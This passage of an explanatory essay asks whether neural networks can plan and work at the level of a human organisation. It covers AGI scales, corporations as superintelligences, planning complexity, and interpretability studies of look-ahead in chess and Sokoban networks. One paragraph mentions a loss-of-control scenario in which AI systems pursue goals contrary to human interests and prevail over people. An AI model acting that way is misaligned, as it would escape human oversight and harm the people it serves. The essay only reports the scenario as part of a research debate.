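# Could neural networks plan and reason as well as a human organisation?

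## The question and the terms it needs

AI researchers and the heads of AI companies disagree about whether larger neural networks with further training could plan and carry out work as well as a skilled person, and then as well as a whole organisation. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, can write a business plan in about a minute. A company that carries out such a plan works at it for years. It hires people, divides the work among them, learns that customers do not want the first product, and changes course.

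Using AI to write a business plan is now ordinary. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, write its own versions of plans that founders had submitted to a European start-up accelerator, a programme that gives young companies money and mentoring. *Evaluating Beyond the Screen* (Zhao, Pineda and colleagues, 2026) reports that entrepreneurs now use ChatGPT for real business plans and loan applications. A wrong price or an invented product in such a document can affect whether they get the money. An investor can read and judge a plan in an afternoon, but it is harder to judge how well the plan is carried out. Csaszar and colleagues describe the feedback on strategic decisions as delayed and noisy. A founder may wait years to learn how a choice turned out, and even then cannot be sure that the choice was the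 cause.

### From neural networks to agents

A neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units that loosely resemble nerve cells. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. During training, an algorithm repeatedly measures how far the network's output is from the desired one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody specifies which features the network should detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, gives the example of image recognition, in which the early layers come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

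A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Afterwards the network has a broad store of information and can continue any passage, but it does not yet reliably do what a user asks. Developers then train it to follow instructions and solve problems, a stage called post-training. The term "language model" usually refers to the network after both stages.

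Reasoning models are language models that have been further trained to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. Bengio and colleagues compare models with and without this training using a riddle about something that looks dark in the morning light, starts high up and ends ground, starts dry and ends drowned. A model without the extra steps answered "sugar cube" and then misread the clues to fit that answer. A reasoning model took the clues one at a time, tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against them, and chose the coffee bean. The steps don't guarantee a good answer, since reasoning models can also fill their chains of thought with irrelevant or repetitive material.

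Both kinds of model produce an output and stop. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and act again. The tools may include a web browser, a store of notes that serves as memory, or control of a computer. Developers call the software that connects the tools to the model "scaffolding". A model can write that the new company should compare three suppliers, but an agent can also look them up, email them, read the replies and cross one off the list.

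Scaling means giving such a system more resources, either in training or at run time. Scaling in training means using a larger network, more data and more computation to produce the model, and for most of the past decade the gains came mainly from this. Scaling at run time means letting the finished model compute for longer on each problem, so that it can write a longer chain of thought or compare several answers before choosing one. The same model may therefore perform better or worse depending on how much computation its user pays for, which makes a test score hard to interpret without that figure. Run-time computation can also be used to run many copies of a model at once, and it then begins to make sense to compare the system with an organisation.

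### Why checkable work comes first

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. A chess program plays many games, and the algorithm adjusts the program's weights to make the choices that led to wins more likely. Because the reward depends on the whole game, the program can learn moves that look wrong in the short term, such as sacrificing a queen. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman use this example in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*.

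Developers now apply the same method to language models in post-training, with mathematics problems and programming exercises in place of chess games. The method needs a source of rewards, which is easy to supply for a verifiable task, one whose result a program can check quickly and automatically. Some tasks are much easier to check than to solve. *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives the example of sudoku, where filling in the grid takes a long time but checking the answer takes a glance. Programmers can make software easy to check in a similar way by writing unit tests, small programs that run a piece of code and report a pass or a fail. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, contrasts such tests with writing, which is much harder to judge. He adds that progress has also been rapid in fields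 with verifiable tasks because they are worth more to business customers, so developers put most of their effort into them.

Developers can also reward answers that human judges prefer, which works for essays and advice and doesn't require automatic checking. But human judges are poorly suited to assessing millions of attempts, because they take time to read, must be paid, and may prefer an answer that sounds right to one that is right.

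Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), also says that a network can practise a task only if it can start a new attempt, make many attempts, and have each one rewarded automatically. A programming exercise meets all three conditions, but running a start-up company meets almost none of them. Founders cannot return to the first day and try a different price, and they get perhaps two or three attempts in a career. Their eventual profit also depends on luck and competitors as well as their own decisions.

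Most work lies between these cases. An auditor can check a company's accounts more easily than its strategy, and a forecast of next month's sales can be checked within weeks. But work on the scale of an organisation takes longer than a short exercise and gives a network far less to practise on. One of the main disagreements about the claim is how much of the skill that networks acquire on checkable tasks carries over to work that is harder to check.

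### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting neural networks to match organisations rests on four premises, which its proponents seldom separate:

1. Neural networks can plan, that is, choose a sequence of actions by working out what they would lead to before taking them, and they can do so in more than one domain.
2. Their planning extends to longer work as developers scale them.
3. Many copies of a network can work together in some organised way.
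4. The result equals what human organisations achieve. It reaches organisational level, meaning performance at least equal to that of a coordinated group of skilled people with a given time to work.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, combines most of these ideas in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026. He describes a "powerful AI" that can be given tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and predicts that by about 2027 computing clusters will be able to run millions of instances of it, each at superhuman speed. Fortune (2026) reports that he compares them to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. The tasks of several weeks correspond to the premise about length, and the millions of instances to the premise about copies. Calling them a country also assumes that so many capable individuals would work together as a whole, which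 is a separate claim. OpenAI has used a scale of progress with five levels, according to Fortune (2024), from conversational chatbots to AI that can do the work of an entire organisation.

Each premise can be true while the next is false, and the first may itself be false. A chess engine calculates many moves ahead but cannot plan a dinner. If other networks could each look ahead only in the one domain their developers built them for, the argument would fail at its first premise.

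An AI system might also be able to plan many kinds of task, but only short ones. An agent may plan an online purchase sensibly and then go wrong when something unexpected appears. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a website pop-up that can derail an entire task. Newer agents may well close the pop-up, but similar errors are a greater worry in longer work. A wrong step that wastes a minute in a ten-minute errand can spoil months of a project if later steps build on it and nobody notices.

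Even if one agent could work alone for months, a thousand copies of it might make a bad workforce. Two of them could rewrite the same file in incompatible ways, and because all the copies have the same weights, a copy reviewing another's work may well miss a mistake it would have made itself. It also isn't obvious that better individuals make better teams. In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised the possibility of a trade-off in training between making individual AIs more intelligent and running more copies of them so that they learn to cooperate at larger scales.

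Copies could cooperate smoothly and still achieve less than human organisations do. A firm of agents might build the product it planned, on time, and find no buyers. Barak and Edelman suggest a general reason for such failures. They distinguish work that people can evaluate on its own merits, such as software or a bridge design, from long-term strategy, which nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. They argue that the world is so unpredictable that additional analytical ability brings diminishing returns in strategy. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI, and doubt that the all-AI firm would have a significant advantage. They wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model, but their point about unpredictability does not depend on the model. Their comparison is more demanding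 than the fourth premise, however, because an all-AI firm could equal today's human organisations and still lose to a human-led firm with its own AI staff.

Since the conclusion needs all four premises, it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, given the ones before it, would give the conclusion about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). This is slightly unfair to the claim, because the second premise may not need to hold in full. Human organisations complete projects that last for decades, although few employees stay throughout, because they split the work into pieces and keep records. Copies of a network might do the same. The second premise would then only have to hold for tasks the size of those pieces, and good organisation would make up the difference even if each copy could not handle larger ones.

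Forecasts of economic change and of risk depend heavily on how well neural networks can plan and reason. If networks plan well only over short stretches, they change what an employee can finish in a day, but people still run the firm. Csaszar and colleagues picture an AI analyst that produces almost instantly what might take a junior employee days, for a manager to question and revise. If networks reach organisational level, customers can rent a whole firm by the hour, and managers' jobs are as exposed as the analyst's. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) lists massive job loss among the warnings in Amodei's essay. The pace of AI development also depends on what networks can do. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. They suggest that it could accelerate if AI speeds up AI research, which is work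 that organisations do. Barak and Edelman's loss-of-control scenario, in which AI systems pursue goals contrary to human interests and prevail, requires systems that can form a strategy and keep to it for years against people who also have AI tools. A network that can do only short pieces of work could still help someone to build a weapon, but a person would have to supply the plan.

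## What organisational level means

Organisations range from village bakeries to Boeing, so any test of whether neural networks could match one must state which organisation, at what work and for how long. Richard Ngo has proposed a scale that specifies at least the number of people and the time they have.

### Time and people

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Ngo argued that a yes-or-no threshold becomes less useful as systems get closer to it, and he replaced it with a scale based on time. A system is a t-AGI if it outperforms most experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task.

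In Ngo's examples, a one-minute AGI would have to beat experts at tasks such as answering questions about a short text, looking up facts and blurring an image in Photoshop. The one-day tasks include negotiating a business deal, developing a new app and reviewing a scientific paper. The one-month tasks include founding a start-up, supervising a large project and writing a new operating system. He gives no examples for one year because he thinks a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything.

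Ngo compares what an AI can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited time, and he doesn't specify how many copies of the AI run. A system that needed a week to outdo an expert's day of work would still count as a one-day AGI, and so would a thousand copies that shared the job.

The word "most" makes the definition somewhat ambiguous. One reader asked how to classify a system that performs at the one-second level on some tasks and at the one-day level on others. The answer depends on which tasks are counted, and Ngo doesn't list them. Another reader pointed out that becoming a surgeon, or learning higher mathematics from scratch, takes longer than a year. A network may acquire existing expertise in training, but if a new profession emerged later, the network would have to learn it the way people do.

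Ngo extends the scale to groups with (t,n)-AGI, a system that beats any group of n people working together on tasks for time t. He does this because he expects the first systems to reach a given level to be far better than any human at tasks a hundredth as long, so comparing them with one person stops being informative. A system that outdid any fifty people working together for a year would be a (1 year, 50)-AGI. At 2,000 hours each, those fifty people would work 100,000 hours in total. The scale needs both numbers because one person working for fifty years, or 100,000 people working for an hour, would put in the same total hours with very different results.

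Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, a system that would outdo all of humanity working together for a year. A reader objected that 8 billion people cannot in practice collaborate on one task, so nobody knows what the system would have to beat. The standard is also unclear for smaller groups, because fifty strangers achieve less than fifty colleagues who have worked together for ten years. Requiring a system to beat any group of fifty would mean beating the best fifty people imaginable. Organisational level is a lower standard, since it requires only the performance of a coordinated group of skilled people.

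### Whether long projects split

Ngo ends his scale at a year because he thinks longer projects can almost always be "decomposed into subtasks that don't require full global context". If he is right, a single copy of a network would rarely have to stay coherent for longer than a year. His example of a longer project, the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, only partly supports him.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat claimed it in about 1637, and Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. The finished argument divides well into separate parts. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey suggested that any counterexample would give rise to an elliptic curve, a kind of cubic equation, that would contradict a well-known conjecture about such curves. Ken Ribet proved this without needing to know how Wiles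 would later prove enough of the conjecture to rule that curve out.

Wiles's part took him about eight years and was harder to divide. After he announced a proof in 1993, a reviewer's questions exposed a gap, and he spent another year on it, partly with his former student Richard Taylor. He closed it when he saw that the reason one method had failed was exactly what he needed to fix an approach he had abandoned years before. A colleague who was given only the gap, without the history, might well have missed this. Ngo concedes that the full context often helps humans, and good notes on the abandoned approach might have been enough. But nobody could have listed the subtasks in 1637, or even in 1980, because finding out how to divide the problem was a large part of solving it. Ngo's claim looks safe for projects whose structure people already know, such as a bank audit, but much less safe for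 projects where people have to discover the structure as they work.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a related objection in the comments beneath Ngo's post. He had once spent a month or two designing a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. By the end he had developed a set of concepts specific to that device, and could immediately list how a weaker laser would affect its performance. Summarising a 10,000-page book might also take a month, but a team can divide up the chapters. Byrnes expected language models to be able to summarise the book soon, but never to do the lidar research without new algorithms. Ngo replied that his scale already counts the research as a one-month task, and that he expected models to become capable of tasks of equal length closer together in time than Byrnes did. The disagreement matters for comparisons with organisations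 because the hours a job takes don't show how much of it has to be done by one person.

### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best at tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel. Its builders can improve it by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that no number of chimpanzees could.

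Bostrom says the three forms differ in "direct reach", meaning the tasks each can do as it stands, but share the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually create the others. For example, a large enough collective of ordinary engineers might design a faster mind. That could take a very long time, so the differences in direct reach matter more in practice.

The guide illustrates the three forms with a search for a fact on the internet. A person who worked at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would finish only a little sooner than one. Extra people help more when they know different things. Amodei's imagined country of fast, brilliant AI instances combines all three forms, whereas an ordinary company has only the advantage of many people.

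### Whether corporations are already superintelligent

Some writers think that enough people working together make a superintelligence. In the video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, Robert Miles, who makes films about AI safety, sets out their case before examining it. They argue that corporations can think about the world in general, outperform individuals across a range of cognitive tasks, and pursue goals, such as profit, that differ from those of humanity as a whole, so they look like misaligned superintelligences. Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* states this view in its title. If this view is correct, any network that reached organisational level would be superintelligent.

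Experiments show groups doing better than individuals. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* surveys several of them. In a 1932 study by Shaw, groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than people working alone. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had rejected them. In 1952 Taylor and Faust found that groups beat individuals at a game of twenty questions, but that groups of four did no better than pairs. A 2010 study by Woolley and colleagues found that a group's results depended more on how well its members coordinated than on their average or highest intelligence. These studies all tested small groups on short exercises, and beating a typical individual is much easier than beating the best one.

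Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* bases its reply on that difference. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on the parts at once. But a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010, before computers could beat professionals, could have let its strongest player choose the moves and would still have lost to the world champion. Corporations also do not think faster than their employees, because adding people does not speed up a chain of thought. Arbital holds that corporate strategy resembles Go more than aircraft design, and that corporations are usually "strategically dumber than their smartest employee".

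The evidence for this last claim is informal. Arbital points out that outsiders can often see a better strategy than the one a company follows, and that share prices often fall after a company does something stupid. But many outsiders also think they see better strategies that would have failed. *Are corporations superintelligent*, from the educational site AISafety.info, relies on thought experiments instead. It argues that no number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute, and that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity where Einstein succeeded. The first example is hard to dispute, while the second is plausible but cannot be tested. One reader replied that a clever enough organisation of ordinary minds might imitate a greater one. Nothing rules this out in principle, though no existing company comes close.

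The history of science doesn't settle the matter either. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, because large scientific communities can't absorb what their members produce. Another, who had worked on the material graphene, replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. Many laboratories could do the first graphene experiments, but a few years later a publishable one was extremely hard. Both explanations fit a decline in advances per scientist, but only the first would be evidence that adding people fails to add insight.

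The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objects to a different step. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang had argued that billionaires who fear a ruthless superintelligence are really imagining their own form of capitalism. In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Alexander agreed that corporations and future AI systems may both pursue a goal while ignoring much of what people value. But he wrote that the resemblance between stars and fusion power plants doesn't show that nobody will ever build such a plant. Some of his readers thought he had missed Chiang's point about the dangers of capitalism. His argument holds whatever Chiang meant, but it addresses only what a resemblance can prove, and not how capable corporations are.

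The dispute is partly about definitions. Bostrom says a collective superintelligence must vastly outperform any existing collective, so no current company can qualify. The remaining question is whether a group can ever be better than its best member at a single hard problem.

### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played one game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. Each side had a day per move, and his opponents, called the World Team, chose their moves by vote. Michael Nielsen describes the game in *Kasparov versus the World*. More than 5,000 people voted on a typical move, and about 50,000 took part overall. Kasparov won after 62 moves.

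Arbital cites the result as evidence that a crowd does not perform much better than its strongest members. Nielsen concludes nearly the opposite, that the World Team played much better than any of its members could have alone. Kasparov said that he had put more energy into this game than into any other of his career and often could not tell who was winning. He also had the unusual advantage of being able to read much of his opponents' discussion as it happened.

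The number of players alone doesn't explain the quality of the play, since Kasparov's predecessor Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an earlier World Team. This time one of the four official advisers, the fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, coordinated the team's work. She collected ideas from the public forum and from stronger players, and kept a public "analysis tree", a map of possible moves and replies with the best arguments for and against each. Voters could see which lines other people had already refuted and work on others. On move 10 she proposed an idea that was new to chess, and from then until move 50 the team played every move she recommended. According to Nielsen, she made better recommendations than stronger players did because she knew more about what everyone else had found.

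A strong player who commented on the essay was less impressed. He argued that foolish votes scatter over many moves, so the experts' choice wins and the thousands of weak voters hardly matter. A slow game also lets people consult books and try out moves on a real board, which removes much of a champion's advantage. At that pace, he would have backed three good grandmasters, working together, against Kasparov. On this view, a small team of experts in effect chose the crowd's moves. Kasparov also had help from strong players and chess programs, so the game was to some extent one small organisation against another.

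*Reinventing Discovery*, Physics Today's review of Nielsen's later book, attributes the World Team's loss to the 51st move, which the team played after someone had compromised the voting system. Later computer analysis does not support this. Kenneth Regan, who worked on the endgame with Krush, wrote under Nielsen's essay that exhaustive computation had confirmed the 54th move as the losing one, and that he had originally suggested it himself. Krush recommended it to the voters, who chose it even though another adviser, Étienne Bacrot, had proposed a move that would have saved the draw.

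A well-run group can outperform all its members on a hard problem when people can explore many lines separately and record what they find, so the claim that a group is no better than its best member is too strong. The group still has to recognise the best idea when someone offers it, which the World Team failed to do at the decisive moment.

### What an organisation has that its members lack

An organisation's simplest advantage is that its members can work in parallel. In an example from AI Impacts, ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one. Members can also specialise, so a hospital can treat more kinds of illness than any one of its doctors could learn to treat. The third advantage is continuity. If Wiles had given up in 1993, much of what he knew about his abandoned approach might have been lost, whereas a firm that keeps good records can lose its founder and still deliver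 next month's orders.

Organisations also have their own money and legal standing. A company can cover the losses from three failed products with the profits of a fourth, or hire someone who knows what its staff do not. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* describes corporations as nonhuman entities that already operate with the legal rights of humans. They can own property, sign contracts and sue. An employee who resigns takes none of these resources or rights with her, however intelligent she is.

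Copies of a network could in principle supply parallel work, divided knowledge and continuity, but other people would have to grant them money and legal standing. Even a network with better judgement than any board of directors would need a person or a company to hold its bank account. Organisations also have weaknesses that a network need not share. *The UFAI among us*, an essay that treats corporations as AI systems built out of people, observes that they pass information down a hierarchy well but up it badly.

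### Three standards

"As good as an organisation" can therefore mean at least three things, each harder to achieve than the one before:

1. The product standard: the system delivers what an organisation would deliver from the same instructions, such as a finished app or the design of an airliner, and does it at least as well.
2. The whole-firm standard: the system fills every role in the organisation. It decides what to make, raises and spends the money, finds customers, answers to regulators and changes course when a plan fails.
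3. The competition standard: the system prevails against human organisations that are free to respond, by copying its product, cutting their prices or using AI themselves.

Ngo's (t,n)-AGI fits mainly under the product standard, because his comparison starts once somebody has set the task. Barak and Edelman apply the competition standard when they compare an all-AI firm with a rival that has a human chief executive. A system needs to meet only the product standard to reach organisational level on a single job, but it would have to meet the competition standard to match what companies achieve over the years.

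A system can do well on the first standard and fail the other two. *From Skills to Talent* (Yu, Fu et al., 2026) describes OneManCompany, software that arranges AI agents like the staff of a firm. It splits a project into tasks, assigns them to agents and reviews the results. On PRDBench, a set of software development projects, it succeeded 84.67% of the time, 15.48 percentage points above the previous best. A later version that succeeded every time, on projects as large as any that a fifty-person software company takes on, would meet the product standard for software.

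Yu and colleagues' system, OneManCompany, does not run a firm on its own. Its chief executive is a human, who also creates and maintains the whole system. When a project needs a skill that the current agents lack, a human resources agent draws up a shortlist and the human approves the choice. Another agent is the chief sales officer, but the benchmark, PRDBench, has no competitors and no customers who might refuse to buy. OneManCompany is open source, so a rival could install the same software and offer the same product at half the price. PRDBench does not test how the agents would respond.

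## What planning is, and whether a network does it internally

The argument's first premise is that neural networks can plan, meaning that they can work out where their actions would lead before taking them. Behaviour based on memory can look like planning, so researchers have searched inside several networks for plans and altered the ones they found to see whether the networks' behaviour changed.

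### A delivery in three steps

Computer scientists describe a planning problem by its states (the situations that can arise), its actions, a starting state and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the changes it makes. Suppose that a van and a parcel are both at a depot, and the goal is to have the parcel at a customer's house. Three actions are enough:

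| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Load | The van and the parcel are in the same place | The parcel is in the van |
| Drive | None | The van, with anything in it, is at the other place |
| Unload | The parcel is in the van | The parcel is wherever the van is |

Loading, driving and unloading, in that order, reaches the goal. If the van sets off first, the parcel is still at the depot and can't be loaded until the van returns. Going back for it gives a valid but longer plan of five actions: drive, drive, load, drive, unload. In larger problems, a valid plan is often much easier to find than a shortest one. A courier with fifty parcels can easily plan to deliver them one at a time, returning to the depot after each, but finding the shortest round trip through all fifty addresses is a classic hard problem.

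A correct sequence of actions doesn't prove that the person who carried it out planned it. A driver who makes the same delivery every morning recalls a known plan, one who brakes at a red light reacts out of habit, and one who follows the dispatcher's route sheet carries out someone else's plan. The differences show when something changes. If the usual bridge is closed, a driver who plans can work out a new route before leaving, while one who relies on memory may not discover the closure until reaching the bridge. Language models are trained on an enormous number of plans, so recall could plausibly explain much of what they do well.

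Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, require a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguish having a plan from search, in which an agent generates several plans, compares their predicted outcomes and selects the best. A network could hold a single plan and improve it gradually without comparing it with another.

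### Why planning is hard for everyone

The delivery problem has six states, because the van can be in two places and the parcel in three (the depot, the house or the van). Each extra parcel triples that number, so twenty parcels give about seven billion states. A problem this large can still be easy, since the courier can deliver the parcels one by one. Planning becomes hard when actions interfere with each other, for example when loading one crate blocks the door to another.

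The computer scientist Tom Bylander proved that planning problems of the delivery type, in which actions make a finite list of facts true or false, are in general PSPACE-complete (*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, 1994). PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Nobody knows a fast method that works on all of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. *Complexity Results for Planning* (Bylander, 1991) had already shown that the result holds even when each action has only two preconditions and two effects. If actions can only make facts true, the problem is NP-complete, which experts believe is easier but still too hard to solve quickly in every case.

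Some plans are very long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Twenty discs take 1,048,575 moves, or about twelve days at one move a second. The rule for choosing each move is simple, but no planner could write out the whole solution quickly.

If the experts' belief about PSPACE is right, Bylander's theorem rules out any network, person or company that can quickly solve every planning problem. The theorem alone therefore can't show that networks plan worse than people. People cope because most of the problems they meet have some helpful structure, and because they settle for good plans instead of perfect ones. Bylander also identified restricted types of planning that a computer can solve quickly. To use his result against networks, a sceptic would have to show that people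 can exploit structure in a way that networks cannot. The theorem also assumes that the planner knows exactly what each action does. A company about to launch a product doesn't know that, and its difficulties are largely ones the theorem doesn't cover.

### Three places to plan

A person can plan a journey in their head, on paper or with route-finding software. A system built around a neural network has three similar options. It can plan within a single pass through the network, in which data goes once through all the layers to produce an output. A language model makes one pass for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. The system can also plan in written intermediate steps, as reasoning models do, because the text from earlier passes becomes input to later ones. Developers can also attach a separate search program, which uses the network to suggest or rate actions and keeps track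 of the possible futures itself.

Strong chess engines often use a search program. In Leela Chess Zero, known as Leela, a network proposes moves and a conventional search program explores what could follow. If the network could not look ahead on its own, the engine's ability to do so would come mostly from the search program, which people wrote. Whether the network can look ahead by itself matters for a forecast that networks will learn to plan in fields such as running a business, where nobody knows how to write the search program.

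### What a single pass cannot do

Most language models are transformers, networks in which each layer lets every position in the text draw information from other positions. The number of layers is fixed, so a long problem gets no more layers than a short one. The computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have studied how this limits transformers. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), they found that everything a transformer can compute in one pass can be expressed in a formal language called first-order logic with majority quantifiers. Sentences in this language can state that something is true of all positions in the input, at least one, or more than half. The result assumes that the numbers inside the network gain digits only very slowly as the input grows.

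This language appears to be too weak for tasks in which each step depends on the one before. One example is tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups, given a written list of swaps such as "first and third, third and fifth". Finding the ball after ten swaps is easy, but most complexity theorists believe that no single formula in this language could find it for lists of every length. If they are right, no fixed transformer could do so in one pass either.

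Written steps remove this obstacle. The network can write down where the ball is after each swap, so each pass has to handle only one swap. According to the same summary, Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that if the number of written steps can grow as a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P. These are the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows in the same way, and computer scientists usually treat them as the problems that can be solved in practice.

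Even in a single pass, a network with dozens of layers may handle quite long lists of swaps, because it can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine those results in pairs, and so get through 1,024 swaps in ten rounds. The hardest of Bylander's problems almost certainly lie outside P, so even a network that writes out its steps could need an astronomical number of them. Both results also concern what a network could compute with some setting of its weights, which training may never find. They show that a transformer that writes out its steps has no built-in barrier to ordinary planning, but not whether any existing model plans well.

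### Looking ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines what Leela's network does in one pass, without its search program. The version studied is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, about the size of a small language model from 2019. Even without search, it is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It handles each of the 64 squares separately, much as a language model handles tokens, so the researchers could examine what it stores about each square.

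The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500. They removed the puzzles that Leela got wrong and those that a weaker version of the network could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough for the easier ones. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. A player who doesn't see the rook move has no reason to give up the knight.

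The main method was activation patching, in which researchers run a network on two slightly different inputs and copy one piece of its internal state from the second run into the first. If the output changes a lot, that piece held something important. Jenner and colleagues changed a detail of each position so that the best move changed, then patched one square at a time. In the tenth layer, patching the square where White's second move would land (h4 in the example) would on average have cut a 50% probability for the correct first move to 13%. Apart from the first move's landing square and the square they had altered, patching the next most sensitive square would have cut it only to about 37%.

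The researchers also found a component that often carries information from the landing square of the later move back to the landing square of the first. When they set a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, this did at least as much damage as a fall from 50% to 18% in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They also trained a probe, a simple program for reading a particular fact from a network's internal state. It identified White's second move correctly in 92% of the puzzles, compared with 15% when they used a copy of the network with random weights.

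Jenner and colleagues make a strong case that the network works out future moves and uses them to choose the present one. They did not test whether it compares several lines of play, and they deliberately chose positions where looking ahead helps. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network handles information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence, though how much it does so varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the network's learned preferences can override its look-ahead, so looking ahead doesn't guarantee a good move. Leela's developers trained it to play chess well without programming it to look ahead, but it can plan only in chess.

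### Plans inside Sokoban networks

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In its general form the game is PSPACE-complete, like planning. Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned to play by reinforcement learning, with no search program or built-in model of the game. The network runs its three layers three times before each move.

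The researchers trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, the answers formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and sometimes changed when the first route ran into a wall. When the researchers made the player stand still for five turns, the routes became more accurate, as we would expect if the network was using the extra computation to plan.

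To test whether the network relied on these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or long walk to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or long route. They then altered the network's internal state to mark the short route as unused and to point towards the long one. Depending on the layer they altered, the player took the long walk and still solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, and pushed the box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random alterations of similar strength succeeded in 28% to 34% of cases for the walk and 4% to 32% for the box.

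Taufeeque and colleagues found weaker effects in a network of the same design, which they tested on difficult levels from a standard collection. Their probe predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But when they altered the direction planned for a box, the box followed the new direction only 49% of the time on average, or 82% when they tried all the alternative directions and counted any that worked without obviously ruining the level. Altering the player's own planned direction worked only 7% of the time on average. The tests are not equivalent, because a network is easier to redirect in a hand-built level with two good routes than in a hard level where most changes lead to failure. The network also tended to return to a better plan once the researchers stopped interfering. The plans for boxes clearly guide the network's play, but the near-perfect figures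 for walking routes are probably due in large part to the simple levels.

The network sometimes walks in circles before a push it cannot undo, and its plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that training has rewarded this circling because it allows more computation before a risky move. They found no sign that the network scores several complete plans and picks the best, though they state this with low confidence. A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), describes part of the mechanism. The network extends a route one square at a time, using learned connections that encode how each push moves a box. When the route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can take over.

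The Sokoban network meets all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions with only about 1.3 million weights. It was trained on grids ten squares wide, yet it solved a 13-by-17 level after Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its final stage, which accepts only the original size, with their probes. This suggests that its method works beyond the levels it trained on, though the method is still specific to pushing boxes. Bush and colleagues also report evidence that a network of the same type, trained on a version of Pac-Man, plans in that game. They leave open whether a network of a general design can learn to plan in any environment.

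### Words chosen in advance

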